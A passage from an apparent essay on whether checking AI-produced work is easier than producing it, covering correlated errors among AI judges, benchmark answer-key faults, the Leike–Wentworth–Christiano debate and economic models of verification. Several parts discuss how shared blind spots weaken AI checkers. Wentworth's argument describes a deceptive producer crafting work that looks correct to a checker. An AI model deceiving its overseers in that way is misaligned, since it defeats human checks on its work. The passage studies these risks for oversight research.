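The improvement in the miss rate is statistically significant, but the miss rate is the number of later cancers divided by all the cancers found, so it also falls when screening finds more cancers. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. Without it, most of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared after the follow-up period, at a later screening, or never. The position paper notes that most of them were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of real benefit.

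This is still the best evidence here that AI can reduce the work of checking without making the checking worse. But the AI mostly replaced the second reader. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI alone never cleared a woman.

### When AI systems make the same mistakes

An AI checker is less useful if it shares the producer's blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI systems accept the same false claim:

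p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two systems' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each system misses 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and 1% of false claims would get past both. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively, would get past both systems.

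Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps only a little. Halving both miss rates would help more, lowering the 4.2% to 2%. In the actual data, mixing families slightly reduced shared misses with one method and slightly increased them with another. These models all judged the same fixed claims, but errors could be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's work.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth is roughly

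k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By this measure, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if they erred independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that another panel, with ten judges, was worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the prompt didn't remove the shared errors.

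*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds to the earlier evidence that this problem grows as models improve.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some of the errors two AI systems share without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both systems whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A system that says yes to both questions must be wrong once. If both systems do this on the same 6 of 100 pairs of questions, they share at least 6 errors. But the method can't detect a system that gives consistent but wrong answers to both questions, so a result of zero doesn't show that the systems share no errors.

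### When the checker is wrong and the work is right

A checker can also be less accurate than the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that AI judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that the judges would also have given. They underrated stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions that the judges got wrong.

Errors by human experts can also lead to correct answers being marked wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. The organisers at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the experts who had supplied the problems looked again and found subtle errors in their own solutions.

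When a very accurate model is graded against a slightly faulty answer key, most of their disagreements can be the key's fault. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions. The key is then to blame for only about 5% of its disagreements with a model that gets half the questions wrong, but about 70% of those with a model that gets 2% wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher share on three sets of physics questions from public sources. Experts examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and blamed the question, the key or the grading program for 148 of them. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

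Rechecking only the disagreements favours the model, because an answer that matches a wrong key is never rechecked. In TheoPhysEval, a match by luck is unlikely, since the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. But some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so an expert and an agent could have made the same mistake. Shen and colleagues avoided this bias by rechecking the labels of all 90 code changes, including those on which the tests and the AI reviewers agreed. They found that eight changes that had failed the stronger tests were good, and three that had passed were wrong.

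## Is checking easier than producing in general?

In several of the cases so far, checking took as long as production, or the checker was less accurate than the producer. Many AI researchers still believe that checking is usually easier. The belief matters because some of them plan to let AI systems do difficult research while people only judge the results.

Leike argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking is generally easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a chess game they couldn't play nearly as well, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. A company couldn't afford to spend as long judging its employees' work as they spend doing it. NeurIPS referees spend perhaps 12 hours on a paper that took over 1,000 hours to produce, yet two committees agree on 77% of decisions.

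Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Games that people can't follow don't attract spectators, so popular games are bound to be easy to judge. The NeurIPS committees agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance, and agreement doesn't show that either committee found the errors. Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to find out what the pills contain.

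### Problems selected for easy checking

Computer science has a formal version of the claim. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square.

Suppose someone has a list of 60 long numbers and wants to know whether any group of them adds up to a given total. If one does, that group is the certificate, and checking it takes at most 59 additions. Finding it by trying every group could take about 37 years at a billion groups a second. Better methods are much faster, but the worst-case time of every known method still grows exponentially with the length of the list.

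Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems in NP have no quick solution, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof wouldn't show that checking is easier than producing in general, because NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), pointed this out in an online discussion.

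Even within NP, only "yes" answers are sure to have a short certificate. A "no" answer here means that every group misses the total, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove this for every such list.

Wentworth suspects that everyday experience involves the same selection. People mostly outsource work they can judge, so they think of that kind of work when they ask whether checking is easy.

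### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write one that halts, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program halts. If such a decider existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the decider on its own code, then runs forever if the result is "halts" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The decider would therefore be wrong about that program.

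Even a short program can be extremely hard to check. A few lines of code can try all positive whole numbers a, b and c, and every whole number n from 3 upwards, and stop if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Writing this program takes minutes, but working out whether it ever stops required proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

When a task has only one right answer, as a long sum does, the checker can redo the work and compare answers, so checking never has to take much more work than producing. Redoing the work doesn't help when many different answers are acceptable. If the task is to write a program that halts, for example, a checker who writes their own learns nothing about whether someone else's halts. Checking can then be harder than producing, because the producer can stick to programs they understand, while the checker has to assess whatever program they are given.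 Reviewing unfamiliar code can be hard for the same reason.

### Sending unclear work back

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that a buyer doesn't have to judge every possible output. If someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that exceeds six inches by a ten-millionth of an inch, measuring it that precisely would be very hard, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile. A buyer who can't tell whether a program halts can likewise ask for a simpler program.

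This policy rejects some good work, which makes the break-even rule harder to meet. If 60% of outputs are good but a third of those are too obscure to confirm, the buyer can use only 40% of the outputs. Machine production and checking together must then cost less than 40% of what it costs to do the work by hand. Plenty of work would still meet that condition.

Wentworth answered that the policy fails against an adversary. A producer who wants to deceive the buyer looks for work that seems clear and correct but isn't, so the buyer sees no reason to send it back. Wentworth also argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

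Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. Whether that chance is enough depends on how much harm a missed defect would do, as the earlier cost example showed.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling out flaws

Christiano accepts that showing a program has no security holes is much harder than writing a secure one. But once someone correctly points to a hole, other people can usually confirm it quickly. If they can't follow the explanation, the finder can prove the point by attacking the system. Christiano looked at some results from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The experiments with AI critics rely on the same idea.

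Another participant objected that fixing one reported problem after another never establishes that none remain, because a critic that stops finding problems may have missed some. Wentworth added that the lack of known counterexamples proves little, because people would mostly fail to notice any flaws that were too subtle to recognise even after an explanation.

Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and for fields where the facts eventually settle the question. The seeded-error experiments come close to such a test, and their results support both sides. The logged password, for example, was easy to miss but easy to confirm. However, researchers plant errors they understand, so these experiments can't show how many flaws a reviewer would still fail to understand after an explanation.

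### Asking the producer for a proof

Several participants thought the halting example was unfair because the producer hands over a program without explaining why it halts. Someone who knows that a program halts can usually explain why (it has no loops, for example). Similarly, anyone with the right software can multiply two large primes, but confirming that the product has exactly two prime factors is very slow unless the producer also supplies the primes. A buyer can avoid the hard cases by requiring a certificate that is easy to check.

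Checking is generally easier than producing when the specification is precise, as formal proofs in mathematics show. Much work has no such specification. In the discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves a buyer's own long-term values. An AI system could supply a proof that one model is best, but the buyer would still have to judge whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. One reply points out that more computing power wouldn't help. The difficulty is that nobody can write down a rule for scoring the fridges, and the choice would be easy for anyone who could.

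### Flaws that buyers don't notice

Wentworth argues in the same post that most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck awkwardly. His neck starts to hurt only later, and he has to think to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect what people buy.

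Easily checked properties may therefore leave out some that matter. The same thing happened with AI-written code, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Even when a failure is visible, it may not be clear which piece of work was bad. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if 100 people each build their part correctly. If each part is right 99% of the time, the product fails 63% of the time. But a failure raises the chance that any particular part was faulty only from 1% to 1.6%, so each worker learns almost nothing about their own work.

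In another reply, a participant argues that hidden flaws in a fridge show that checking isn't easy, but would show that it is harder than producing only if the buyer could build a better fridge more easily than notice the flaws. Some participants dispute that Christiano ever thought checking was easy in general.

This distinction resolves much of the dispute, which is less about the verification ratio than about how often a check misses a flaw and how much harm a missed flaw would do. Buying a fridge is clearly right, because building one by hand would be very expensive and a hidden flaw usually does little harm. Wentworth is mainly worried about delegating alignment research to AI, where missing a single property, such as a system's ability to deceive its developers, could be fatal. An easy check is of little use there unless it misses almost nothing.

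Having humans do such research wouldn't remove the problem, though. As Leike observes, if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a person who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it.

### Verifier's law

Wei uses the difference between producing and checking to predict what AI will learn. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a check scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

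The law has five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size meets all five criteria. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a sophisticated form of guess-and-check, has been used on problems like this.

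Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular, so his evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

The law suggests that AI should improve fastest where checking is already easy. Formal mathematics and software both fit this well. In software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle much longer tasks when success meant passing tests than when it meant getting maintainers' approval. GDPval fits less well, because its reviews are slow and its graders often disagree, yet the leading OpenAI model's score more than doubled within a year. Skills learned on easily checked tasks may carry over to other work, or developers may have trained on quick approximations of expert judgement. Wei doesn't say how much should carry over, so the law makes no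 clear prediction about work that is hard to check.

If the law holds, machines are hardest to train on the tasks where delegation requires the most reliability. A task with a verification ratio of 0.9, for example, is worth delegating only to a machine that succeeds more than nine times in ten. People can sometimes avoid this problem by making a task easier to check, as Cognition did with FrontierCode.

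A check that works well at first can also become inadequate. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates possible discoveries, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. Suppose half of its 10,000 candidates are wrong, and the check passes all the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. If 2,000 candidates are correct and new, the system adds 2,000 discoveries and 50 errors, so about 2% of the additions are wrong. Once it has found the easy results, perhaps only 20 candidates are correct and new. The system then adds 20 discoveries and still adds 50 errors, so about 71% of the additions are wrong.

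Training on those errors could make the system repeat them. To avoid this, the miss rate has to fall about as fast as the supply of new discoveries does. A proof checker like Lean's kernel largely avoids this problem because it almost never accepts an invalid proof, but a panel of AI judges might not.

### An economy limited by checking

Catalini and colleagues assign each task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

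cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / experience

Knowledge includes both public information and a firm's own data. Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. They can afford to check the work when verification fits their budget, which depends partly on how much of the harm from a mistake they would have to pay for. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The examples in the table are illustrative.

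| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: code with good tests | Runaway risk zone: a five-year corporate strategy |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone: choosing a laboratory's next field |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks in the safe industrial zone, where tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to check. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 70 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to check, and 40 are both. The verifiable share is 40%, and the 30 tasks that are cheap to automate but not affordable to check are in the runaway risk zone. If more computing power makes 95 tasks cheap to automate but checking doesn't improve, the verifiable share can't exceed 50%, and at least 45 tasks will be in the risk zone. Competition may push firms to automate those tasks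 anyway, because much of the harm from undetected mistakes falls on other people.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that human time will limit how much useful work AI can do. This is partly true by definition, because they count a check as verification only if it still needs human judgement. Once a check becomes a fixed procedure, such as a set of tests, they reclassify it as execution. How much human time limits the economy depends on how large the human part of checking is and how fast it shrinks. That part was small for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but for GDPval's deliverables it was the graders' entire review.

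In the model, AI can also do the checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues include a large penalty for blind spots that the producer and the checker share, but they assume its size and don't measure it. Measured overlaps in blind spots are substantial but limited. At the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family, a second system in the earlier example would still catch more than half of the false claims that the first one missed. An AI checker can therefore add information even when it shares some of the producer's blind spots.

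Dividing by experience is also questionable. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI advice better than beginners did, but in one study experienced developers were no better than others at finding security holes. Using experts can also make checking more expensive. If an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, the formula gives a 50% higher cost.

The model gives serious reason to worry about training, because people gain experience partly by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at the time spent practising divided by the rate at which skills fade. If practice falls from half of people's time to a tenth, experience falls by four-fifths and checking becomes five times as expensive. Simulated practice could make up the difference if employers paid for it.

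Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall fits the worry about lost practice, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

### When checking is free but instructions aren't

Even a free and perfect check wouldn't remove all the human work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that the AI system can't infer what the person wants. The person has to specify those. They also spend time dividing up the task, checking the output and correcting it, so the total human effort is

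(ν + c_d + c_v + c_c) × E

E is the number of decisions, ν is the share that are novel, and the other three terms are the effort per decision of dividing up the task, checking and correcting. Suppose a task has 1,000 decisions, 10% of them are novel, and each novel one takes a minute to explain. Checking takes three seconds per decision. Ignoring the other two terms, the person spends 100 minutes explaining and 50 minutes checking. Automatic tests could remove the 50 minutes of checking but not the 100 minutes of explaining, because a test can reject a wrong answer without showing what the person wanted.

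The break-even rule should therefore include W, the cost of writing the specification:

(W + G + V)/P < a

Someone who does the work alone makes the same decisions but doesn't have to explain them. If explaining them takes a quarter as long as doing the work, delegation saves time only if the acceptance rate is above 25%, even when production and checking take no time.

Liang emphasises that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task, however good the AI becomes, unless the AI can handle the whole task alone. He acknowledges that this follows from his assumptions. In his simulations, effort per decision fell from 1.05 units when the AI could infer none of the person's intentions to 0.06 when it could infer 99%. An employer would probably care more about this 17-fold reduction than about the fact that a task twice as long still takes twice the effort.

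The evidence that novelty causes the bottleneck is indirect. Liang cites a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. He attributes the delay to the novelty of their tasks. However, the trial apparently didn't measure novelty, and coding tools have improved greatly since then. GDPval offers some support for his explanation, since GPT-5 did worse when researchers shortened its instructions.

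Some very large tasks need almost no specification. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Mathlib, while the first proof ran to 17 million lines. Liang accepts that human effort needn't grow with the task when the goal is fully specified and a machine can check whether it has been met. He also accepts that his model would fail if an AI system learned enough from early decisions to need less and less guidance as the task went on. As of March 2026, he knew of no system that did this.

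But a goal can seem fully specified when it isn't. Liang imagines a client asking an AI system to spend $10,000 to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The client may reject an app that is legally doubtful or likely to collapse after six months. Neither condition was in the request, and the client may not have thought of them before seeing the result.
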